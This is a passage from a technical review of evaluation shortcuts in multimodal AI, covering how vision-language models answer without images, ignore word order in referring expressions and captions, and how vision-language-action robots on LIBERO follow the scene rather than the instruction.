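The mirage score overstates how much a model can work out from the text, because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose every question has four options and a model answers half the questions correctly with images. If it can work out nothing from the text alone, it guesses at random without images and gets 25% right. Its mirage score is then 25/50, or 0.5. On a yes-or-no test, where guessing gives 50%, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses without them would have a mirage score of 0.71. One of the six benchmarks, on radiology, consists of yes-or-no questions.

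A rough correction is possible. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with chance c of success, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)c, so k = (accuracy − c)/(1 − c). Dividing the k without images (accuracy b) by the k with images (accuracy s) gives

(b − c)/(s − c).

In the first example this is zero, as it should be. Asadi and colleagues report enough data to apply it to MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 university-level questions that they describe as having four options each. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

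| MMMU-Pro | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Even after correction, a third to a half of these models' performance on a test of visual understanding doesn't depend on the pictures. But a single ratio is a poor summary of a model. In the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest ratio mostly because it performs worst with images.

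Asadi and colleagues also state that in every case the score without images was larger than what the images added. Their own results for Gemini 3 Pro on two other benchmarks contradict this. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, it scored 32% without images and 69% with them, a gain of about 37 points. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, it scored 38% without images and 78% with them, a gain of about 40 points.

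Blind scores also depend on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on most categories of question than when they didn't mention the missing image. They suggest that a model that behaves as if it had a picture draws on patterns it doesn't use when told to guess. Whatever the reason, people who screen a benchmark by asking a model to guess will probably miss some questions it can answer blind.

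All these models were trained with images, which were removed only for the test, so their blind scores measure what a particular model can do with the text. Thomason's retrained baselines instead measure how well a model can do when it is trained to exploit the text. Asadi and colleagues took the same approach with a text-only language model of 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, which they trained on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was released a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions. The trained model must have learned regularities in how the questions and answers were written.

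### Luck, leaked wording and world knowledge

A model can answer correctly without the image for quite different reasons, and a single percentage doesn't separate them. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, quote a question about what had created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing". Without the picture, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered that it was a flash flood or a flow of mud and debris, and invented some uprooted trees as evidence. The mention of mud and rescue workers had revealed the answer, so the question's writer could repair it by asking only what had created the channel.

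*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (DatologyAI team, 2026) gives an example from AI2D, a benchmark of school science diagrams: "How many stages are in the development of a mosquito?" Anyone who has learned that the answer is four can ignore the diagram, and rewording the question would not change that. In another of the paper's examples, the model answers a question about the colour of a toilet by reasoning that most toilets are white, a guess that will sometimes be wrong. Some apparent knowledge may also come from memorising the test itself, since benchmarks are public and models train on text from the internet. Asadi and colleagues found that merely mentioning the dataset's name raised the models' accuracy.

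Repeating a test helps identify lucky guesses, because they don't repeat reliably. Guo and colleagues ran all 522 of their tasks three times without the pictures or video. GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.6%, compared with 53.6% when it had them. Asked whether a rower had passed in front of or behind another boat, it correctly said "behind" on the first attempt without the picture, then changed its answer on the second and third. It passed 67 tasks at least once without the pictures or video, but only 4 on all three attempts. If each attempt had been a coin toss, about one in seven of those 67 tasks, or ten, would have been passed all three times. The results therefore show little sign that the model knew the answers, beyond the occasional leak.

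Blind success is harder on this benchmark than on the others because the free-text answers must meet every criterion and the tasks avoid specialised knowledge. The blind prompt also instructed the model to admit when it lacked information and not to guess. Given GPT-5.1's results when it was explicitly guessing, the 6.6% score may be somewhat too low, but it is still far below the 45–50% on MMMU-Pro.

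Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) report another exception in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* They took 540 images from public benchmarks and had a model write four new questions about each, one of them from the image alone. Without the images, six fairly small open models scored about 1–9%, even on the original questions, which they answered correctly 40–69% of the time with images. High scores without images are common but not inevitable, and they depend on the model and how it has to answer as much as on the pictures.

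Answer options account for a good part of the difference. When the DatologyAI team removed the options from AI2D and asked models to answer in their own words, the average accuracy of 27 models fell from 78% to 41%, even though they still had the diagrams. Where a question needs its options, the team reorders them several times and gives credit only if the model is right every time, so a model is very unlikely to get credit by guessing. Neither change addresses questions that a model can answer from general knowledge without the diagram.

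Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) reduced the effect of lucky guesses in *MMGist* by asking each question many times. They gave five models 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without the images, and each model answered every question eight times, for 40 answers per question. The average text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. They then removed every question that the models got right more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions. Models guessing at random on a four-option question would get about 10 of the 40 answers right, and hardly ever more than 20. So the models must have had a better basis than chance for their answers to most of the 9,465 removed questions (41% of the total).

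### Why a filtered benchmark doesn't stay clean

Filtering on one attempt per model is much cruder. The DatologyAI team give the probability that at least one of M models guesses an N-option question correctly as

1 − (1 − 1/N)^M.

With their 27 models and four options, the chance that at least one model guesses correctly is over 99.9%, so they discard a multiple-choice question only when a larger number of models solve it. For open answers, where a lucky guess is unlikely, one model is enough. They report that blind models can answer over 70% of the questions in VQA v2, the dataset that Goyal and colleagues had balanced. This figure can exceed the 50% limit on paired questions because that limit applies to each model separately. If one of the 27 outputs "yes" and another outputs "no", together they solve both halves of a pair.

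Asadi and colleagues filter more strictly. Their method, B-Clean, removes a question if any of the models under comparison answered it correctly without the image. If three models guessed independently among MMMU-Pro's four options, lucky guesses alone would lead B-Clean to remove 58% of the questions. It removed 75%. On MicroVQA, which has five options, the figure from luck would be 49%, and B-Clean removed 77%. Most of the questions it discards may therefore be valid visual questions that a model happened to guess correctly.

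On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, down from 61.5% and below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter could produce a score this low even if the images didn't confuse the model. It keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 answered wrong without images, so whenever the model gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again. A model used in the filtering would score zero if it ignored images and answered consistently, while a model not used in the filtering would get 20% by guessing at random. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the cleaned scores with those of models that weren't used in the filtering.

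Such a filter also shares VQA-CP's weakness. If the answer a model would guess from the text alone is always wrong, the model can rule it out and raise its chances on a four-option question from one in four to one in three without using the image. For example, if the filter removes every white toilet, the model can rule out "white" whenever it is asked about a toilet's color.

The more basic problem is that a filter depends on what the filtering models knew at the time. MMMU-Pro already leaves out the MMMU questions that text-only models could solve. The three models in the table above still answered between 772 and 858 of its 1,730 questions correctly without the images, when chance would give about 430. Some of the 340 to 430 answers above chance probably come from knowledge that the filtering models lacked. For example, a model that has never read about a rare skin disease needs the photograph,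 while a later model may recognise the disease from the patient's age and symptoms in the question. Once the benchmark is public, its answers may also end up in training data.

Both newer filters have this problem. The DatologyAI team used models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues mostly used the smaller, cheaper versions of commercial models. The strongest current models know much more. Yuan and colleagues report that 27 models kept almost the same order after filtering, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the DatologyAI team note that even a random selection of questions will preserve the order of models that differ widely in strength, so the correlation is weak evidence that the questions need images.

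In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) filter the questions separately for each model, because different models agreed on the expected answer less than 80% of the time, so one model may guess an answer that another would not. The pictures in their benchmark show rare but real situations in which the expected answer is wrong. Each model first answers without the picture, and they drop the questions it gets right, for that model only. They then add the picture and count how often the model repeats its first answer. GPT-5.5 did so on 26% of the remaining questions. The rate fell substantially with size in each family of open models they tested, for instance from 52% to 30% in InternVL3.5, but Ma and colleagues stress that size doesn't solve the problem.

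The procedure can be repeated with each new model, which a fixed list of approved questions doesn't allow. It also compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the picture, which shows whether the picture changes the answer. A model may keep its first answer because it misread the picture, and the count doesn't distinguish that from ignoring the picture.

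## Picking out what a phrase describes when word order matters

Removing the text shows whether a model needs it, but a model may use the text and still miss much of its meaning. Suppose a photograph shows a plate with a cup on either side, and the model must find "the cup left of the plate". A model that links "cup" and "plate" to the right kinds of object still has two cups to choose from. It must also use the word "left" and apply it in the right direction, because "the plate left of the cup" contains the same words but refers to the plate. If the photograph showed only one cup, the model could find it from the word "cup" alone.

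Researchers call a phrase that describes a particular object a referring expression. In a typical test, a model receives a photograph and a referring expression and has to identify the object described, either by choosing from a set of boxes around objects or by drawing its own box. Much of the work uses RefCOCOg, also known as Google-Ref, a dataset of people's descriptions of objects in everyday photographs.

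### Shuffled phrases

In *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) altered the phrases in this dataset and trained two models from scratch on the altered data. Both models had components for representing relations between objects. The table gives the percentage of test phrases for which each model chose the right box.

| What the model received with the photograph | CMN | LSTM+CNN-MIL |
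|---|---|---|
| Original phrase | 70.5 | 68.4 |
| Words in random order | 67.5 | 63.0 |
| Nouns and adjectives only | 68.7 | 64.4 |
| Nouns only | 64.2 | 59.7 |
| Adjectives only | 58.5 | 53.3 |
| No phrase | 41.1 | not tested |

Shuffling the words lowered scores by only 3 to 5 points, and dropping verbs and prepositions such as "behind" lowered them even less. But neither change removes all the structure. Shuffled phrases still contain "behind", and phrases reduced to nouns and adjectives keep those words in their original order, so a model can still take the first noun as the target.

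With no phrase, CMN was right twice as often as random guessing, which was right 20.4% of the time. The dataset only includes an object if the photograph contains several of the same type, so a model can usually rule out the only bench in a picture. Of the 90 types of object, 43 were the target less than 1% of the times they appeared. Cirik and colleagues built a simple system that relies on these patterns and uses the phrase only to predict the type of object. Its top choice was right 48.8% of the time, and the target was among its top two 84.2% of the time. Predicting the type is therefore usually enough to narrow the choice to two similar objects. Using the rest of the phrase, CMN scored about 22 points higher than this system, and it still scored about 19 points higher when the words were out of order.

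Like the retrained baselines for navigation, these results show how little the dataset requires of a model, but they don't show whether CMN ignored word order when it was trained on ordinary phrases.

### Rewriting a phrase so that the target changes

Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, put the same question to people. They shuffled the words of each phrase in the RefCOCOg test set and asked five crowdworkers to choose the object it described. For 83.7% of the phrases, at least three of the five chose correctly. Word order may still matter to the meaning of some of these phrases, because people can often guess the original order from what they know, such as that purses hang from chairs. But a model can get these phrases right without reading the words in order. The other 1,568 phrases make up a set called Ref-Hard.

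A model might still pass Ref-Hard by favouring objects that were often the target in training. Akula and colleagues therefore wrote another set, Ref-Adv. For each phrase in Ref-Hard, they asked crowdworkers to describe the object that people had most often confused with the target after the shuffling, while keeping most of the original content words. For example, "A chair with a purse hanging from it" became "The purse which is hanging from a chair". They kept a new phrase only if at least two out of three other workers could find its target.

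| Correct (%) | Full test set | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 65.8 | 54.5 | 42.9 |
| CMN | 69.4 | 68.6 | 49.5 |
| MattNet | 78.5 | 65.9 | 54.6 |
| ViLBERT | 83.6 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| People (100 phrases per set) | not tested | 95 | 96 |

The models scored 13 to 24 points lower on Ref-Adv than on the full test, though the paper's abstract gives the drop as 12% to 23%. CMN's score fell by less than a point on Ref-Hard but by 20 points on Ref-Adv, probably because it relied on patterns learned in training that happened to fit the original targets.

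The two sets together give a rough check on whether a model uses word order. If two phrases contain the same words but describe different objects, a model that ignores order gives the same answer to both and can be right about only one. Its scores on the two sets therefore can't add up to more than 100% over matched pairs. GroundNet's add up to 97%, which gives no evidence that it uses order, even though it relies on a parser to work out each phrase's grammar. ViLBERT's add up to 143%. The check is rough because Ref-Adv has more than two phrases for every one in Ref-Hard and the words don't always match. For example, a phrase about a giraffe eating leaves became one about the giraffe that is *not* eating leaves, and a model could tell the two apart by the extra word without using its position.

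Ref-Adv also tests less than it seems to, because a model can pass the purse example by looking for whatever the phrase mentions first. The same rule works when "a green couch across from a white couch" becomes "a white couch across from a green couch". The rule relies on word order but doesn't require knowing what "hanging from" or "across from" means. Testing whether a model understands "hanging from" would require a picture with a second purse that isn't hanging from a chair.

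### Two pictures and two captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of captions instead of single phrases. The two captions contain the same words, or at least the same parts of words, in a different order, and the model has to match them to two pictures. For example, one photograph shows some plants surrounding a lightbulb, and the other shows "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote the 400 examples.

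The models in this test give each caption C and image I a score s(C, I) for how well they fit. If C₀ belongs with I₀ and C₁ with I₁, an example counts as correct under each of three measures as follows:

- Text score: each image prefers its own caption, so s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁).
- Image score: each caption prefers its own image, so s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).
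- Group score: all four inequalities hold.

With random scores, each inequality holds half the time, so the chance that both hold is 25% for the text score and 25% for the image score. The group score requires the two correct pairings to score higher than the two incorrect ones. There are six equally likely ways for two of the four pairings to rank highest, so the chance is one in six, or 16.7%.

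| Winoground (%) | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| FLAVA (image-text matching) | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

No model reached the chance level for the group score. A model that ignores word order should do worse than chance, because it gives both captions the same score for any given image and so can't prefer the right one. It also can't match each caption to its image, since the image that fits the words better will score higher with both captions. It would therefore score zero on all three measures. If a model is slightly sensitive to word order but much more sensitive to which image fits the words better overall, its text score will be near or above 25% and its image score close to zero. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, shows roughly this pattern.

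CLIP's higher score on 26 of the examples supports this reading. In these, the swap changes the words themselves, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". CLIP's text score was 80.8%, slightly above the human score of 76.9%, compared with 22.8% on the 233 examples that rearrange words for relationships and properties.

Some Winoground failures have other causes. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning about the image and text, and 12.5% had unusual or nearly ungrammatical wording. But neither problem would make a model do better on "watching the present" than on ordinary sentences.

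### How much of the gap remains

Newer CLIP-type models have barely improved on Winoground. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) gives group scores of 10.8% for SigLIP 2 and 13.3% for its largest version. Models built around a large language model do much better. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) report 69.75% for GPT-4.1, compared with a previous best of 58.75%. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. The researchers couldn't include GPT-5 because it did not provide the word probabilities needed to calculate s(C, I).

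Zhu and colleagues also argue that the group score underestimates models, and propose a test of the whole matching:

s(C₀, I₀) + s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀) + s(C₀, I₁).

If a model prefers one of the images regardless of word order, this preference adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out, leaving only the model's sensitivity to which caption goes with which image. An older SigLIP model rose from 10.25% on the group score to 67% on this measure. Chance is now 50%, so the model is still weak, but it has a little sensitivity to word order that the group score had hidden.

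GPT-4.1 rose to 91.38%, which Zhu and colleagues present as the first result above the human score of 85.5%. This comparison is unfair to the people, because their 85.5% is a group score. Any example that passes the group score also passes the new measure, so people would score at least 85.5% on the new measure and probably more. The crowdworkers also judged whether a single caption matched a single image, so they couldn't use the fact that each of the two images goes with exactly one of the two captions, which the new measure assumes. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model can turn a correct matching into a correct group score by training briefly on its own answers, but this also relies on knowing how the test groups its examples.

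### Why training doesn't reward word order

Winoground is small and covers many kinds of sentence, so *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark with over 50,000 cases. Most pair an image with a true caption and a version with two words or phrases swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the true caption 63% of the time when the swap affected a relationship and 62% when it affected properties, as in "the crouched cat and the open door", where guessing would give 50% in both cases. Another model, BLIP, scored 88% on properties but gave an 81% probability to "the grass is eating the horse".

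A bag of words records which words a text contains but not their order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether this was enough for retrieval, a task on which such models had done well. In retrieval, a model has to find the right caption for an image among thousands, or the right image for a caption. When they shuffled the words of every caption, most models lost only a little accuracy. The models could still find the right picture from jumbled words, so they evidently had useful links between words and what the pictures showed. But they couldn't reliably distinguish who was eating whom, which shows that a model can link nouns to objects correctly while ignoring how the words combine.

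CLIP's training explains why. At each step, the model receives a batch of images and captions and learns to score each image's own caption above the others. A picture of a horse eating grass might appear alongside captions about buses, pizzas and tennis players. The words "horse" and "grass" are enough to pick the right caption, so learning their order would barely reduce the training loss. Matching words alone would fail only if another caption in the batch had nearly the same words but a different meaning, which is rare in captions from the web.

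Yuksekgonul and colleagues added such captions to CLIP's training by swapping words in the true ones, and also added similar images. CLIP's score on relationships then rose from 63% to 81%, and its score at picking the original caption from five versions with different word orders rose from 46% to 86%. But the model may have learned to reject implausible sentences, such as "the grass is eating the horse", without comparing them with the picture.

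### False captions that give themselves away

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how well this rule works. They had two language models, one that scores plausibility and one that scores grammar, choose between the captions without seeing the images. On nine of ten existing tasks, including some from ARO, these text-only models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP. Programs had made the false captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words, producing sentences such as "Olives and grapes inside a plate" and "Right has word another word."

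The test for one shortcut had therefore introduced another, which casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. CLIP's 63% is still good evidence that it makes little use of word order, because it did poorly even though implausible captions made the task easier. An improvement to 81% is much harder to interpret, since the model may have learned to reject odd sentences.

Hsieh and colleagues built their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, to close this shortcut. They had ChatGPT write false captions that were fluent and made sense, and checked by hand that each was false for its picture. They then calculated two differences for each example,

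g = M(true caption) − M(false caption),

one with the plausibility model as M and one with the grammar model. For each example in which the true caption looked better by a certain amount on both measures, they kept an example in which it looked worse by about the same amount, and removed the surplus. A rule that picks the more plausible or more grammatical caption is then right about half the time. On the 7,512 examples that remained, training with swapped captions helped much less than the earlier benchmarks had suggested.

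But the balance holds only for the two models that Hsieh and colleagues used. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only model on captions, including captions from the dataset that SugarCrepe's true captions come from. It scored 82.3% on SugarCrepe without images, higher than CLIP's 72.9% with images.

Part of the reason is length. Over a third of SugarCrepe's false captions add an object or property to the true one, such as a trash can beside the fire hydrant. A language model calculates the log-probability of a sentence as

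log P(C) = Σ log P(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁),

where each term is zero or negative, so longer sentences tend to score lower. Choosing the caption with the higher total was right for 92–94% of these examples. Dividing by length doesn't solve the problem. For added objects, the rule was then right only 16% of the time, so anyone who noticed could choose the other caption and be right 84% of the time.

Length can't explain all of these results. On the examples that swap two objects or two properties, which most resemble ARO's, the text-only model scored 72% and 79%, while CLIP scored 61% and 64%. The filter evidently missed other differences between human-written and ChatGPT-written captions. A grammar model used as a filter scored 52.7% on the whole benchmark, but two related models scored about 68%, and a different language model scored 79.5%. Filtered image benchmarks have the same weakness.

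*COCO-Tree* (2025) describes current vision-language models' scores on SugarCrepe as "already extremely high". If text alone can give 82%, such scores are weak evidence of progress. Udandarao and colleagues recommend group scores like Winoground's. With these, a model that always chooses the more plausible caption is wrong once in every pair, as with the paired photographs in VQA v2, so its text score is zero.

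### Commands that need all their words

Experimenters can decide exactly which objects compete with the target in a simulated grid, which is hard to do with photographs. gSCAN uses such a grid. An agent receives a command such as "walk to the red square cautiously" and must output the steps to carry it out. The benchmark was supposed to test whether agents can combine familiar words in new ways. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) explain in *ReaSCAN* why it often didn't.

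Every gSCAN command has a verb and one noun, with optional words for colour, size and manner. The scrambled command "square cautiously red to walk the" can be put back together in only one sensible way, so an agent loses nothing by treating it as a bag of words. In many grids, the agent doesn't even need all of the words. In one test, the target is a "yellow square", a phrase that never occurs in the training commands. Both colour and shape were needed to identify the target in only 62.7% of the test examples. Colour alone was enough in 25.2%, shape alone in 10.6%, and either one in 1.4%. An agent that had never learned what "square" means could therefore be certain of the target in over a quarter of the examples.

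The problem comes from the other objects on the grid. The gSCAN program picks them at random from the kinds not named in the command, so a grid may well contain no yellow circle to confuse with the yellow square. If the command includes a size, the program adds an object that differs from the target only in size, but most of the remaining objects could change colour or shape without affecting the right answer.

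ReaSCAN uses longer commands and chooses the competing objects, or distractors, to match them. A command might ask for something that is in the same column as a blue cylinder and in the same row as a small red circle. Three kinds of distractor then catch different mistakes:

- Some would become the target if one property changed, for instance if the agent took "blue cylinder" to mean "blue circle".
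- Some would become the target if the properties traded places, so that the command mentioned a red cylinder and a small blue circle. The words are the same, so an agent that ignores their order can't tell which object to choose.
- Some satisfy only one of the two conditions, such as being in the right column but the wrong row.

The program also checks that exactly one object fits the full command. If the agent goes to the wrong object, the experimenter can often see which part of the command it missed, which a wrong answer in Winoground doesn't reveal. Two neural networks that had scored about 98% on gSCAN did substantially worse on ReaSCAN. When the program can't build every kind of distractor for a command, it fills the gaps with random objects, so some grids are probably still easier than intended.

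### Recent models and crowded pictures

Photographs with several similar objects can have much the same effect. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different test set with the same name as Akula's, containing 5,000 phrases. Each picture contains at least two other objects of the target's type, including one that fits part of the phrase. About a fifth of the phrases contain a negation. Dong and colleagues tested two models, without retraining them, on scrambled phrases. They also replaced each phrase with "the one", so that the model had to guess from the picture. A model's box counts as correct if its overlap with the right box is at least half the total area the two cover.

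| Correct (%) | "The one" | Scrambled phrase | Original phrase | Share of the phrase's benefit kept when scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, RefCOCOg | 38.3 | 75.3 | 89.9 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, new Ref-Adv | 21.4 | 41.5 | 58.3 | 54 |
| InternVL-3-14B, RefCOCOg | 38.2 | 74.9 | 88.5 | 73 |
| InternVL-3-14B, new Ref-Adv | 22.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 54 |

The last column gives the share of a phrase's benefit over "the one" that remains after scrambling, calculated as (scrambled − "the one") / (original − "the one"). Scrambling lowers scores by a similar amount on both datasets, roughly 14 to 17 points, but the original phrases improve scores less in the new dataset. By this measure, word order matters considerably more there, although about half of the benefit still comes from the words alone. The models may also recover the order of some scrambled phrases, as people do, which would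 raise the share, or do worse on them simply because they are unusual, which would lower it.

More recent models do better. On a public subset of 1,142 phrases, the largest Qwen3.5 model drew the right box for 68.0%, but only for 56.6% when the picture had seven or more competing objects. Versions of Qwen3-VL that reason before answering scored about 10 points or more above versions of the same size that answer directly, so some of the difficulty seems to lie in working through the phrase. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, report 65.1% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B and 64.7% for Gemma 4 31B. When a phrase described a car that is not silver, another model, Nemotron, chose the silver car. It seems to have matched the words "car" and "silver" but missed the effect of "not".

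Sato and colleagues raised accuracy to 69.8% by choosing a box on which several of these models agreed, since models from different families are less likely to pick the same wrong look-alike. Some of the remaining errors come from imprecise boxes rather than misread phrases. Nemotron got 51.5% of the boxes right at the usual overlap threshold but only 9.5% when the threshold rose to three-quarters, so it often found the right object but drew a loose box around it.

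*What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) separates the phrase from the rest of the task more directly. Its pictures contain an average of 47.7 other objects of the target's type, by an automatic count, and its phrases can be long chains, such as one that identifies a woman by how close she is to another person, and that person by how close they are to a third, who is near a trolley with a pink poster. The model must answer a multiple-choice question about the target, such as what colour or material part of it is. On real photographs, the best of the models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini models, answered 52.8% correctly.

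When Mundra and colleagues marked the target in the picture instead of describing it, accuracy rose by about 15.5 points on average. Difficulty with the phrase probably accounts for only part of this gain, because a mark also removes the need to search a crowd for a small object. Accuracy rose further when they greyed out or removed competing objects, so even after a model has identified the right woman, it can still attribute someone else's coat to her.

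## Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A robot told to "put the bowl on the stove" has to find both objects, much as the models above had to find a cup beside a plate, and then move the bowl. Many robots do this with vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers typically start with a model already trained on many pictures and texts, then train it on demonstrations in which people steer the robot remotely. The VLA outputs a short sequence of movements, then processes a new camera image before outputting more. Developers hope that the model's existing knowledge of language will also let it follow instructions that nobody has demonstrated.

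They usually report its success on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. LIBERO has 130 tasks, but the standard test, as *DIVA* (2026) describes it, uses 40 of them in four suites of ten:

- LIBERO-Spatial varies where the target is. Two identical bowls may differ only in their position relative to other objects.
- LIBERO-Object varies which object the robot has to pick up.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same arrangement and varies what the robot has to do with them.
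- LIBERO-Long has longer tasks with several steps.

The LIBERO benchmark tests robots on the same tasks they were trained on. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects and goal stay the same, and that only the starting positions shift, by amounts too small to see. Outside LIBERO-Goal, each scene has only one task, so a robot that recognises the scene can pick the right task without the instruction.

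### How little the instruction adds

Write v for what the robot sees, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, start from the inequality

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side measures how much the instruction reveals about the correct action to someone who already sees the scene. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. If every demonstration in a certain kitchen has the instruction "put the bowl in the drawer", both are zero. If 95 of 100 demonstrations have that instruction and five have "put the bowl on the stove", the instruction can add at most 0.29 bits. With ten equally common instructions, the limit is 3.3 bits.

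*APT* (2026) derives what this means for training. Suppose H(ℓ | v) is at most some small number ε, and compare the lowest loss a policy can reach with the instruction, L_VLA, with the lowest it can reach from vision alone, L_VA. Then

L_VLA ≤ L_VA ≤ L_VLA + ε.

Training can therefore reward a policy only slightly for using the instruction. *APT* argues that the policy then tends to ignore the instruction, because a policy that depends only on the scene is simpler and gradient descent favours it. The small reward doesn't imply this by itself, so the claim about how networks learn needs experiments to support it.

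LIBERO is an extreme case. Lian and colleagues also trained policies on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of real robot recordings, and found a loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The loss is about 60% higher without instructions, so the instruction helps to predict the action in more varied recordings, although Lian and colleagues call the two values comparable.

### Taking the instruction away

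*When Vision Overrides Language* tested three trained VLAs on LIBERO with the instruction removed. Lian and colleagues instead trained a VLA without instructions and compared it with one they trained normally. The last row of the table shows this pair.

| Success on LIBERO (%) | With instructions | Without | Spatial, without | Object, without | Goal, without | Long, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
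| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-GR00T, retrained | 96.5 | 71.4 | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |

On LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so a policy without instructions can do no better than to pick one of them and be right a tenth of the time. This is the ceiling B from the start of the report, and three of the four models score almost exactly that. With instructions, all four score between 95% and 98% on LIBERO-Goal, so they must be using the instruction there. OpenVLA-OFT loses almost nothing without it on LIBERO-Object and nearly everything on LIBERO-Goal. Whether a VLA learns to use language therefore seems to depend a good deal on how many tasks shared a scene in training. (Even on LIBERO-Goal, a policy may only have tied each sentence to a remembered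 movement, which *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) calls instruction-action binding.)

π0's low score doesn't show that it follows instructions better than the others, since it never trained on blank ones. The retrained model avoids this problem, as the retrained baselines did in the navigation experiments. Lian and colleagues also trained a model without instructions for RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchens. It succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions.

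In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested OpenVLA-OFT with blank instructions and reported a large drop only on LIBERO-Long. This is hard to reconcile with the table, since the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal differ only in their instructions.

### Asking for something else

A robot that works without instructions might still follow one that conflicts with its training. Testing this requires a counterfactual instruction, which is feasible but differs from the one the robot learned to expect in that scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 such tasks. Some target an object that was only part of the background in training, some change which object the robot must pick up, and some involve several steps with new targets. Others use objects that were missing from the training data.

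The benchmark reports a grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the named object, and a success rate, the share in which the robot completes the task. A robot that reaches for the right can and then drops it has followed the instruction but lacks the skill to finish. The grounding rate may also include accidental touches, when the gripper hits the named object on its way to another. The researchers scored the trained task in the same way, to see what the robot did when it didn't follow the instruction.

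| Share of trials (%) | Touches the named object | Completes the requested task | Completes the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

The last column shows that in most trials, π0.5 competently did something nobody had asked for. Task difficulty therefore isn't enough to explain the scores on the requested task, though those scores alone might have suggested that the tasks were too hard.

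The researchers then removed the trained object from the scenes in one suite and kept the instructions the same. Average success for OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 doubled from 20% to 40%, and the grounding rate rose from 39% to 64%. The robots evidently could do many of the tasks they had failed, but the familiar object had drawn them away. An emptier table is also easier to work on, which may account for some of the gain. The robots still failed 60% of the time without the trained object, so it wasn't the only cause of failure.

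The same habit affected the order and number of steps that real robots carried out. After π0.5 had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana, the researchers asked it to put only the apple on the tray. It often then added the banana too.

### Replaced goals, swapped objects and nonsense

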